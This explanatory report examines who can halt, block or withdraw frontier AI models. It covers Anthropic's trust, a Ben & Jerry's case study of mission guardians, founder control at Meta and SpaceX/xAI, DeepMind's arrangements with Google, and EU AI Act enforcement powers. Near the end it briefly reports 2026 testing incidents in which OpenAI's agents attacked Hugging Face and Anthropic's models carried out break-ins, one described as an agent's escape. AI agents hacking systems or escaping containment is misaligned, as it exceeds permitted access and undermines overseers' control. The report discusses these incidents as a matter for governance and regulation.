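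The trust will be hardest to overrule once the founders' and employees' special shares lapse, which could take decades if the founders stay. Mowshowitz expects them to lapse well after the date by which Anthropic itself thinks AI will have transformed the world. Until the shares lapse, the trustees can best influence a dangerous training run by choosing, before it starts, directors who would be willing to stop it.

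## Ben and Jerry's and the case against mission guardians

Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust that elects most of its board. Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, argue that such a trust is much less dangerous to a company if investors can overrule it. They study mission guardians, people who can override a for-profit company's investors to protect a stated mission and who choose their own successors. Their main evidence comes from the ice-cream maker Ben and Jerry's.

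### An independent board inside Unilever

The consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. To close the deal, it accepted a subsidiary board that it could not control. Unilever filled two of the 11 seats. Independent directors held the other nine. They elected one another, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

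Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran the finances and operations and hired the staff. The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and decided where its charitable donations went. A majority of the directors could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. This was something like a right to block an AI model's release, but the staff who would carry out the board's decisions all answered to Unilever's appointee.

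The two sides mostly kept their quarrels private for two decades. The board says its objections in 2008 saved a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, that the chief executive wanted to close.

### The 2021 decision and its reversal

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. Zinger kept selling in the settlements, apparently because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of their location. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

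The announcement also said that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added that line against the board's wishes, and the directors had to go to NBC News to disown it.

At least half a dozen US states used laws against boycotting Israel to order their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and other plaintiffs filed class actions in Israel and the United States. Zinger had been a licensee with 18 months left on his contract when the board acted. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him ownership of the business and permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

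The board sued Unilever, and the two sides settled that December. Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to give $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. The two sides soon disputed these terms too. In March 2024, an arbitrator upheld one of Unilever's refusals to approve Mittal's choices. The board sued again in November, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations to Jewish Voice for Peace and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, Fortune (2024) reported.

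In 2025 Unilever dismissed the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, David Stever. Ben & Jerry's claimed he was dismissed for supporting its activism (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The co-founder Jerry Greenfield then left, saying the company had lost the independence on which its sale had been based (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). In December Unilever separated its ice-cream brands into a new listed company, Magnum, and kept a 19.9 per cent stake (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*).

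Magnum changed the subsidiary's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting the years they had already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees. Magnum says the changes follow the merger agreement. The former directors are challenging them in court, but a federal judge dismissed major parts of their lawsuit in August 2026 (Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). The next month, Magnum accused Mittal of having been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Ben Cohen, the other co-founder,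 sees the dispute as being about whether the company "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with".

### How much the boycott cost Unilever

Gioino puts the fall in Unilever's market value at $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The lower figure matches a New York Post report from November 2021, when the shares had fallen 13 per cent (Daily Alert's *Trending Topics*). The higher one comes from an Israeli television channel, which measured a 20.7 per cent fall over six months. Both figures cover the whole fall, whatever caused it. JNS's *Unilever posts $26 billion in losses since announcing boycott* describes the losses in a subheading as "not directly connected to boycott".

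The first week gives a better idea of how much of the loss was due to the boycott. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, and its shares fell 8 per cent that week, a loss of about $12 billion. But on 22 July, three days after the announcement, the company published disappointing results, and the shares fell by as much as 6 per cent, or $9 billion. That leaves roughly $3 billion for the boycott and everything else that happened that week, or 12 to 15 per cent of the usual figures.

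This is a crude estimate. Some investors may have sold on 22 July because of the boycott, and some of the boycott's effect may have come later. But later falls had other causes too, including Unilever's failed bid for a division of the drug company GSK in January 2022. The states' sales don't explain much either, because their funds sold almost $1 billion of holdings, less than 1 per cent of the company's value, and other investors bought what they sold.

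Fried and Reiter use a more cautious figure of almost $10 billion and mention the poor results. However, their figure seems to rest on the same 6 per cent fall, which the headline of the article they cite attributes to commodity prices. Their broader point may still hold, because even $3 billion is about nine times what Unilever paid for Ben & Jerry's. The dispute also gave investors who were already unhappy another reason to criticise Unilever. The fund manager Fundsmith cited it, among other examples, when it accused Unilever's management of being obsessed with displaying its sustainability credentials (The Algemeiner's *Unilever to Place Subsidiary Ben & Jerry's Into Separate Division* (2022)).

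### The argument against guardians nobody can remove

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians may do too much, as well as too little, which is what most critics expect because they think guardians will give in to investors, founders and staff. Nobody can measure a benefit to humanity well enough to pay people for achieving it, so guardians have no financial incentive to pursue the mission well. If investors can't remove them either, nobody can hold them accountable.

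The result may be what the paper calls "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission. The Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales of the ice cream in the territories, but their actions made those sales permanent. The paper says the same of OpenAI's board, because it put investors at risk by dismissing Sam Altman in 2023, after which he returned and several safety-minded researchers left.

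Fried and Reiter therefore prefer Anthropic's arrangement as it stood in May 2026, when a large enough majority of stockholders could end the trust's power. They expect trustees who know this to avoid anything most investors would strongly oppose. They also think investors would not interfere if humanity really were at risk, either because they agreed with the trustees or because they feared public criticism and government intervention.

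Outside investors have not held that power since Anthropic's listing, so the argument supports the new version of the failsafe less well.

The paper claims less about society's interests than about investors'. In a footnote, the authors concede that they do not know whether it is socially desirable for OpenAI to have guardians whom investors can't remove. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses, but he does not specify which dispute.

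### Two breakdowns at three companies

Fried and Reiter found only three companies where guardians could pursue a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests. At two of them, investors had no way to remove the guardians, and the arrangement broke down at both. If such guardians failed at only one company in three, there would still be a one in nine chance of both failing. But the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted 21 years and OpenAI's 2019 structure about four, which makes two breakdowns in 25 years of operation, or 8 per cent a year. At that rate, a company would have a better than even chance of a breakdown within ten years. Neither calculation deserves much weight with so few cases.

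The OpenAI case also only partly fits the theory. The board endangered investors, but the share sale it had put in doubt still went ahead.

At Ben & Jerry's, the directors' mission failed because they had too little power. Unilever could transfer the Israeli business to Zinger without their agreement. If they had been able to stop that transfer, they would have got much of what they wanted but harmed Unilever even more. Giving investors a way to remove the directors would have protected Unilever, but it would have helped the mission only if it had deterred the directors from starting a dispute they were going to lose. Nor were their positions secure, since Magnum removed them by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of this is disputed, and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years.

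The paper also counts what the guardians cost but doesn't estimate what the social mission earned. Patagonia and Dr. Bronner's, which market themselves partly on their values, argued in Fortune (2026) that such missions are good business. They cited a study in which purpose-driven companies returned up to five times as much as the S&P 500 index over 20 years. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion, and successful companies may find it easier to afford a mission. Ben & Jerry's shares had lost nearly half their peak value by 1999, when its founders still ran it as they liked.

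### When investors would use a failsafe

A failsafe that restrains guardians when they act rashly can also restrain them when they are right to act, because investors bear the full cost of a halt but only part of the harm it prevents. Suppose halting a release would cost a developer's investors $50 billion, while going ahead would carry some chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage, including the loss of the company's entire $1 trillion value.

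| Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm avoided by halting, for everyone | Expected loss avoided by halting, for investors | Is the halt worth $50 billion to society? | Would investors remove the guardians? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $1 billion | No | Yes |
| 2% | $200 billion | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | Yes | No |

In the first row, the failsafe works as Fried and Reiter intend. The last row fits their prediction that investors would leave guardians alone in a real emergency. But when the chance of catastrophe is between 0.5 and 5 per cent, the halt is worth its cost, yet investors would still gain by removing the guardians who ordered it. Guardians who expected to be removed might never order the halt.

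Investors who own shares in many other companies would suffer more of the damage, so they would accept a halt at lower probabilities. But they would still have to believe the guardians' estimate. If the guardians put the risk at 10 per cent and the managers persuaded investors that it was 1 per cent, the failsafe would remove guardians who might be right.

### Ice cream and catastrophic risk

The two kinds of mistake also differ greatly in the harm they can do. The most a rash board can do to its investors is destroy the company. A developer that releases a dangerous model could harm far more people than its investors, and may be unable to withdraw it. It would therefore be reasonable to accept more unnecessary halts at an AI developer than at an ice-cream company.

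In Fried and Reiter's view, the Ben & Jerry's directors had also strayed from their brief. The company's governing documents listed 11 social priorities, such as sustainable farming and opposition to a growth hormone for cows, and described the mission as "nonpartisan". An AI safety committee that blocks a dangerous model, by contrast, is doing what it was set up to do. A narrow mandate could therefore prevent some rash decisions without giving investors a failsafe. It would not prevent all of them because, as the paper points out, many AI projects raise safety questions and guardians could interpret the mandate broadly.

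The comparison works best where someone else can do what the guardians forbid. Zinger already knew how to make and sell the ice cream, and OpenAI's researchers could have resumed their work at Microsoft. Fried and Reiter add that competitors without guardians will take up any profitable projects that a company with guardians abandons.

### Companies that foundations own

Self-appointed owners have a much longer record in northern Europe, where foundations control large companies such as Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin, and the brewer Carlsberg. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, used Danish data to show that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. Copenhagen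 Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* reports Thomsen's summary that foundation-owned companies live five times as long as other types of companies.

That number probably overstates the effect of foundation ownership. A founder is more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already established and profitable, while the comparison group may include many young firms that were always likely to fail. Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's and Carlsberg's, helped pay for the research, though the grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' independence. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also endowed Thomsen's professorship, according to Copenhagen Business School.

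Even when discounted heavily, the Danish record is evidence against the idea that people whom investors can't vote out will usually run a company badly. Fried and Reiter answer that these foundations have little reason to quarrel with investors. Most of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's purposes, such as funding medical research, depend on steady income from the company. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey also depends on income from its company, which it uses to support a school. The OpenAI Foundation also profits when its company does well, but its mission may require it to block a profitable model.

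This is a good reply, and it limits what the Danish findings can show about AI. There is only a little evidence about harm to outsiders, which would be the most relevant kind. In a talk summarised in Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, Thomsen reported that foundation-owned firms tended to do better on environmental and social ratings. These ratings mostly measure routine conduct, like emissions and recycling, and don't show whether an owner would give up a major product because it was dangerous.

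The findings on patience apply better to AI developers. Nobody can demand dividends from a foundation, and a company with little debt can more easily survive a few months without a new product. A foundation might well accept a three-month delay to fix a dangerous model. It would find it much harder to order a halt that could ruin the company, because an industrial foundation's most important goal, as Thomsen and colleagues define it, is to preserve its company.

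## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: control by a parent company or a founder

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no mission guardian, so the people who can stop their work are those who own or run them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns DeepMind outright. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026.

### DeepMind's attempt at independence

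Google offered DeepMind, a London laboratory, money and computing power when it bought the company in 2014. DeepMind could have stayed independent, and its founders, led by Demis Hassabis, wanted protection in return. In the year before the purchase, the companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to 9to5Google, citing the magazine *1843*. The agreement barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create. Neither company named the board's members, though all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

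On paper this power was very broad, since a board with sole control of a system could stop its training, block its release or withdraw it. But the power would begin only when DeepMind had built AGI, and someone would have to decide when that had happened. A dangerous model that fell short of AGI would remain under ordinary management.

The agreement also became a contract between a parent company and its own subsidiary. The sole shareholder of an English company can replace its directors, and the new directors can agree to change a contract or decline to enforce it. The founders might have been able to sue if they had signed as individuals, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the text. 9to5Google's view that the board gave DeepMind solid legal backing looks too optimistic given what followed.

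DeepMind's leaders do not seem to have been satisfied with the agreement either, because they spent years asking Google for more legal independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a nonprofit-style legal structure, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). In a partial spin-out, Google would have kept a stake while other owners held the rest. The nonprofit structure would have gone further, because Google could have funded DeepMind or bought its research but would have had no ownership right to choose its directors.

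The founders argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google answered that the change made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind. *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, a forum post, quotes both positions from The Verge's account of a Wall Street Journal report. Google's answer was commercially reasonable, since it would have given up control of something it had paid for. Its case grew stronger with each year it funded DeepMind, so the founders had their best chance of getting a different legal form before they sold.

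Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the effort was over, Fudzilla (2021) reported. He said an ethics board consisting mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who had moved to Google, sat on the board, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join it. Such a board can give good advice, but nearly all its members worked for Google, which wanted the products.

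In its accounts for 2021, DeepMind (2022) said its mission was to solve intelligence "to advance science and benefit humanity". Its activities included research and development services for other companies in the group. No attorney general or donor can enforce a mission that appears only in a directors' report. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit.

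Google DeepMind has since set up two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks projects against Google's AI principles, and the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks. Employees lead both councils, so Google's management can overrule their advice or replace them.

Google's management can stop a training run, block a release or withdraw a model. Alphabet's board can dismiss the managers, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold roughly half of Alphabet's votes through supervoting shares. Apart from them, only a regulator with a separate legal power can compel any of these people to act. Google has withdrawn a running feature at least once, in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after some were historically inaccurate. It acted quickly, but the feature was embarrassing the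 company and earned it little, so the episode is poor evidence of what Google would do about a profitable model with a danger that customers could not see.

### Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, owns nearly all the Class B shares. Shareholders quoted in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends before its annual meeting, say he holds about 61 per cent of the votes and 13 to 14 per cent of the economic interest.

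That gives him about 3.4 billion votes, against about 2.2 billion for all other shareholders combined, so they cannot outvote him. Meta's board could still dismiss him as chief executive, as OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he could then replace the directors who did it.

In May 2026, Meta's shareholders voted on ten shareholder proposals, two of which concerned AI. One asked for a report on how Meta oversees its use of data for AI, and the other concerned data protection and generative AI chatbots. *Meta AGM Results*, by the newsletter writer corpgov, estimated how the votes would have gone without Zuckerberg's votes, assuming he voted all his shares against the proposals.

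| Proposal | Support, all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results for each class of share | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |

Both AI proposals would have failed even without Mark Zuckerberg's votes, because most of Meta's other investors did not want even a report. His votes did defeat the proposal to abolish the extra votes attached to his supervoting shares. They probably also secured the re-election of one director, John Elkann, who won 82.7 per cent of the overall vote but only an estimated 44.6 per cent of the vote among other shareholders.

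Even a winning vote would not have forced Meta to do much. The one-vote-per-share proposal, for example, only requested that the board take "all practicable steps" towards the change, over seven years or another period the board could justify.

Meta responded to the AI data proposal by saying that it already had an internal risk review and that its board's audit and privacy committee oversaw its use of data for AI. All of Meta's directors except Zuckerberg count as independent under stock-exchange rules. They can ask management hard questions, and they have no salary from Meta to lose. But they need Zuckerberg's votes to stay on the board, so they are poorly placed to stop a project he wants to continue.

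Investors have tried to restrain Meta's AI work by selling shares. Supporters of equal voting point out that Meta lost $214 billion of market value in October 2025, when investors became alarmed by its spending on AI. Directors who feared being voted out might have cut the budget, but Zuckerberg could keep spending because the shareholders who sold could not outvote him. Founder control here protected a founder whose investors wanted him to spend less, although people usually defend it as protection against investors who want a company to go faster.

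Zuckerberg has also used his position to hold a product back. In September 2026 he said Meta had delayed the launch of a model in its Muse family because of safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. The decision came from inside the company, and it shows that a founder-controlled developer will sometimes wait. However, Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present it as proof that companies can restrain themselves. His choice to delay this launch is also weak evidence of whether he would accept a much longer delay that let a competitor overtake Meta.

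Zuckerberg could order a halt to a model's training as easily as to its release. Withdrawing many of Meta's earlier models would be harder, because Meta published their weights.

Outsiders can put pressure on Zuckerberg mainly through the courts. In November 2025 he and other Meta directors agreed to a $190 million settlement with shareholders who accused the board of failing to supervise his handling of users' privacy. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reports, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at annual meetings. Sums like these give Meta a reason to be more careful. But the settlements came years after the products were in use, and an AI accident might not leave that much time to respond.

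### xAI's benefit status and its mergers

xAI began in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company and became a benefit corporation only the following month. Its stated purpose was to create a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to the Future of Life Institute. Almost any AI company could claim to be doing that, and the wording does not mention safety. Nevada also requires benefit corporations to publish annual reports on the good they do, though they may leave out financial and proprietary information.

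xAI dropped the status in May 2024, after about 13 months. The public lost a yearly report and a vague purpose, which is not a great deal. The change still removed the only part of xAI's legal form that required its directors to think about anyone besides its owners.

xAI then bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's much larger rocket and satellite company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Musk controlled all three companies, so no independent buyer examined xAI's safety record and bargained over it. The dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in June before selling shares to the public.

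SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024. Its *Restated Certificate of Formation* allows it to carry on any lawful business and does not commit it to any public benefit. The certificate defines "Founder" as Elon Musk.

SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each, like Meta's. Musk was due to hold about 82.3 per cent of the votes after the listing if the banks took up their option to buy extra shares. SpaceX (2026) announced that they had done so in full by the time the sale closed on 15 June. Class B holders also elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up, by themselves for as long as any Class B share exists.

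SpaceX's directors can't dismiss Musk even if all of them want to. Only a vote of the Class B holders can remove him from the board or from his posts as chairman and chief executive, and he owns most of Class B. In 2023, OpenAI's directors at least had the legal right to dismiss Altman.

Musk's family could inherit this control. Class B shares normally lose their extra votes when sold, but the charter lets holders pass them to family members, including children and siblings, with all ten votes each. An heir who had never managed an AI project could then choose most of the board of a company that trains frontier models.

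SpaceX tells investors that Musk does not work for it full time and that its charter lets him own or run competing businesses. If its directors objected to a dangerous AI project, he could presumably pursue a similar one at another of his companies.

### Limits on SpaceX's shareholders

When directors harm a company, a shareholder can sometimes sue them on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Shareholders used this kind of suit, called a derivative suit, to obtain Meta's privacy settlement. SpaceX's bylaws allow derivative suits only by a shareholder or group owning at least 3 per cent of its shares, the highest threshold that Texas law permits for a listed company.

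SpaceX valued such a stake at about $53 billion. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* and Fortune (2026) give lower figures, $37 billion and $45 billion respectively, because they used lower valuations of the company. At a listed Delaware public benefit corporation of this size, stockholders would need $2 million of stock to sue over the balancing duty.

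People who bought shares in SpaceX's offering would struggle to gather enough stock to sue, because they would need to pool about three-fifths of all the shares the company sold. But Fortune slightly overstated the difficulty when it concluded that only Musk would be likely to own enough, since shareholders can combine their holdings and a few early investors may own large stakes.

Plaintiffs who got that far would have to prove that a director breached a duty through fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act outside the company's powers. Carelessly approving a dangerous release is none of these.

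The bylaws also control where and how shareholders may sue. According to SpaceX, shareholders must begin in the Texas Business Court. A case goes to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court, only if another court has made a final decision not to transfer it there. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new* (2026) calls the rules a layered system, which is more accurate than the Texas Lawbook's description of arbitration as compulsory for all claims under federal securities law.

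Wherever the case is heard, shareholders can't bring a class action, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with the same complaint, and they give up the right to a jury. An investor who loses $5,000 because SpaceX misled the market about an AI model would have to sue alone, which would cost far more than that.

Some of these rules may not survive a legal challenge. A federal court has enforced a similar 3 per cent threshold at another Texas company, but SpaceX admits that nobody has tested its claim that a state court can hear cases that federal law reserves for federal courts.

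Putting a proposal to a vote is also much harder at SpaceX than at Meta. To propose anything other than a director nomination or some procedural motions, shareholders must own 3 per cent of the voting shares, hold them for at least six months and solicit support from holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18 per cent of the votes. Anyone who wanted a vote on a report about AI safety would therefore have to ask Musk for his support, and the proposal would fail if he refused.

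SpaceX kept this structure when it sold the shares, although large investors had objected before the listing. The comptrollers of New York State and New York City and the Californian pension fund CalPERS wrote in May to object to six features, including the limits on removing Musk and his holding three top posts at once. The Council of Institutional Investors, in CII (2026), warned that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" in running the company.

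In practice, Musk alone can halt xAI's training, block a release or withdraw a model. He cannot be removed unless he votes for it, and no shareholder can compel him to act. In July 2025 xAI restricted a running system, temporarily stopping its chatbot Grok from posting text replies on X after Grok had published antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. The company acted after the public had already seen the problem, as Google did when it withdrew Gemini's pictures.

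### The argument over founder control

A founder with most of the votes can stop a project as soon as a danger becomes clear. Zuckerberg doesn't have to persuade a board that fears a fall in the share price, and no activist investor can replace him for missing a launch. Meta's directors make a similar argument on commercial grounds, saying that the share structure lets them concentrate on the long term. A founder may also have the staff's loyalty. Altman's dismissal from OpenAI failed largely because employees wanted to follow him, and employees would have less reason to revolt against a halt that their own leader had ordered.

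This argument works only if the founder cares about more than money. If a halt would cost a $1 trillion company $50 billion and a catastrophe would destroy it, ordinary investors gain from the halt only when the chance of catastrophe is above 5 per cent. The threshold is the same for a founder, because both losses are proportional to the size of the stake. With 14 per cent of the company, Zuckerberg would lose $7 billion from the halt and $140 billion from the catastrophe. Musk has roughly 46 per cent of SpaceX's shares, counting restricted shares that already carry votes. A stake that size in the $1 trillion company would lose $23 billion from the halt and $460 billion from the catastrophe.

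A founder who cares only about the value of his shares will therefore be no more cautious than the investors he can ignore, but he can be far more cautious if he worries about the public, and nobody can punish him for it.

The argument against founder control is that nobody can make a careless founder stop. Musk or Zuckerberg might underestimate a risk or believe a competitor would handle the technology worse. Directors who depend on a founder for their seats are also less likely to tell him he is wrong.

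The two sides are partly arguing about different powers. Supervoting shares let a founder stop a project at once, which does no harm to safety, but they also let him prevent anybody else from stopping it, which is the danger.

Suppose a founder would halt a dangerous project 70 per cent of the time, and an independent committee would do so 50 per cent of the time. If only the founder can order a halt, 30 per cent of dangerous projects continue. If either can order one, and they judge independently, only 15 per cent continue. Giving both this power also causes more false alarms. If the founder would needlessly halt 5 per cent of safe projects and the committee 10 per cent, together they would halt 14.5 per cent. Those extra false alarms seem worth accepting for a technology that could kill large numbers of people.

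A company could therefore keep its founder's power to order a quick halt and add a committee with its own right to block a release. Anthropic's structure partly does this, since its founders have 50.1 per cent of the general vote but do not elect most of the board. At SpaceX, Class B shareholders must approve any charter amendment that changes the rights of their shares, so Musk would have to agree to share his power. Founders who would agree to this may already be cautious, and so have less need of a committee than others.

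### What securities filings give outsiders

American securities law requires listed companies to disclose much about who controls them, so anyone can read how many votes Musk has, who can remove him and how much stock a shareholder needs to sue him. DeepMind's agreement with Google was private, and most of what is publicly known about it comes from people who spoke to journalists.

Shareholder proposals can draw out information even when they fail. In response to the proposal on AI data, Meta told investors that it trains its models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram and on people's chats with its AI systems. It said it does not use private messages between friends and family unless someone in the conversation shares them with the AI. Few outsiders could have obtained such a statement by asking, and Meta could face legal trouble if the statement proved false.

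However, the disclosure rules exist to protect investors. Companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a worrying safety test result may not meet that standard at a company worth more than a trillion dollars. SpaceX can describe AI risks in general terms without reporting what a particular model did recently. Alphabet reports on the whole group, so it need not disclose much about Google DeepMind. DeepMind's British accounts cover its finances, and the 2021 accounts did not appear until September 2022.

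Meta also does not publish how each class of shareholder voted, so corpgov had to estimate the figures. Most shareholders other than Zuckerberg apparently supported a proposal to publish this breakdown, but his votes defeated it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that enforces these rules, can punish a company for misleading investors about a model's risks, but it can't stop a company that describes those risks accurately from releasing the model.

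## What regulators in Europe, the United States and China can order

Some regulators, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission, can stop a developer from releasing a model. Their powers apply equally to a charity, a public benefit corporation and a company controlled by its founder. The European Union can keep a model off its market, and China requires companies to register many AI services before offering them to the public. American state laws mostly require developers to publish and report information. None of these laws gives a regulator a clear right to stop a training run.

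### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) on the European market. The developer can be a company, a public authority or any other body, based anywhere (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). The Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that lawmakers designed to escalate.

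The mildest power is to request documents and information, under *Article 91* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A panel of 60 independent experts can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office an alert, which needs only a simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

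Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can get access to everything the developer's own employees can use, which may include the source code, the weights and the computers that run the model. The Commission can also make the developer turn off its logging so that it can't see which tests the evaluators run.

The strongest of the three powers is in Article 93, which lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, or withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

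Article 101 sets a maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to every offence the article lists, including withholding information or access, for which Christoph gives a lower figure.

Because the maximum fine is based on last year's turnover, it can be small relative to the current revenue of a fast-growing company. If a developer's turnover was €20 billion last year and is €60 billion this year, the maximum fine is €600 million, or less than four days of its current revenue. Withdrawing a popular model from Europe could easily cost more than that. The Commission could presumably fine the developer again if it kept refusing, but before each fine it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

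The Commission can act before opening that procedure if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets it order interim measures in such cases, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence so far points to a breach of the Act, and it doesn't need anyone inside the company to agree.

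The AI Act refers only to requesting that a developer withhold a model. The Commission's power to order this comes from a regulation it wrote about its own procedures, and a developer could argue in court that such a regulation can't create so strong a power. Article 101 of the Act also doesn't list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to fine the developer for the underlying breach.

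The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Under EU law, suing does not automatically suspend a decision, so a developer ordered to keep its model off the market would have to comply during the case unless the judges suspended the order.

### Whether the Act reaches models in testing

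The incidents that most alarmed regulators in 2026, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the break-ins by Anthropic's models, happened during tests. The AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers therefore argue the Act does not cover these tests.

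Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues for a broader reading of the Act, under which a developer puts a model into service when its own staff start using it, even if no customer ever does. This would apply only if the staff or the people using the model's output were in the EU. The Act exempts models built and used only for scientific research, but Apollo Research thinks this exemption is too narrow to cover a model that helps to develop products.

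If this reading is right, the Hugging Face case could depend on how else OpenAI was using its research model. If European staff already used it for everyday work, OpenAI had arguably put it into service before the test. If OpenAI had only ever tested it, the exemption probably applies. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase describes tests that a developer plans to run outside the laboratory, so an agent's accidental escape doesn't fit it well.

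Anthropic's position may be weaker because the exemption covers only activity before a model's release. If one of the models was already on sale in Europe when the tests took place, Anthropic could not easily rely on the exemption for that model.

The Commission seems to take a fairly broad view of when developers' duties begin. LexisNexis reports that the Commission's guidance recognises some duties during development, including a duty of notification. But a duty to tell the Commission about a model in training does not itself give the Commission power to stop the training. The Commission might try to stop it by using its power to request measures that reduce systemic risk, but Article 93 mentions halting only in connection with the market.

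The gap is hard to defend on safety grounds. Legislators reasonably did not want researchers to need a regulator's approval for every experiment, but they could have exempted small experiments without also exempting 1,200 agents with hacking skills.

### The first requests, and an older power that regulators have used

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor the use of their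 models. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

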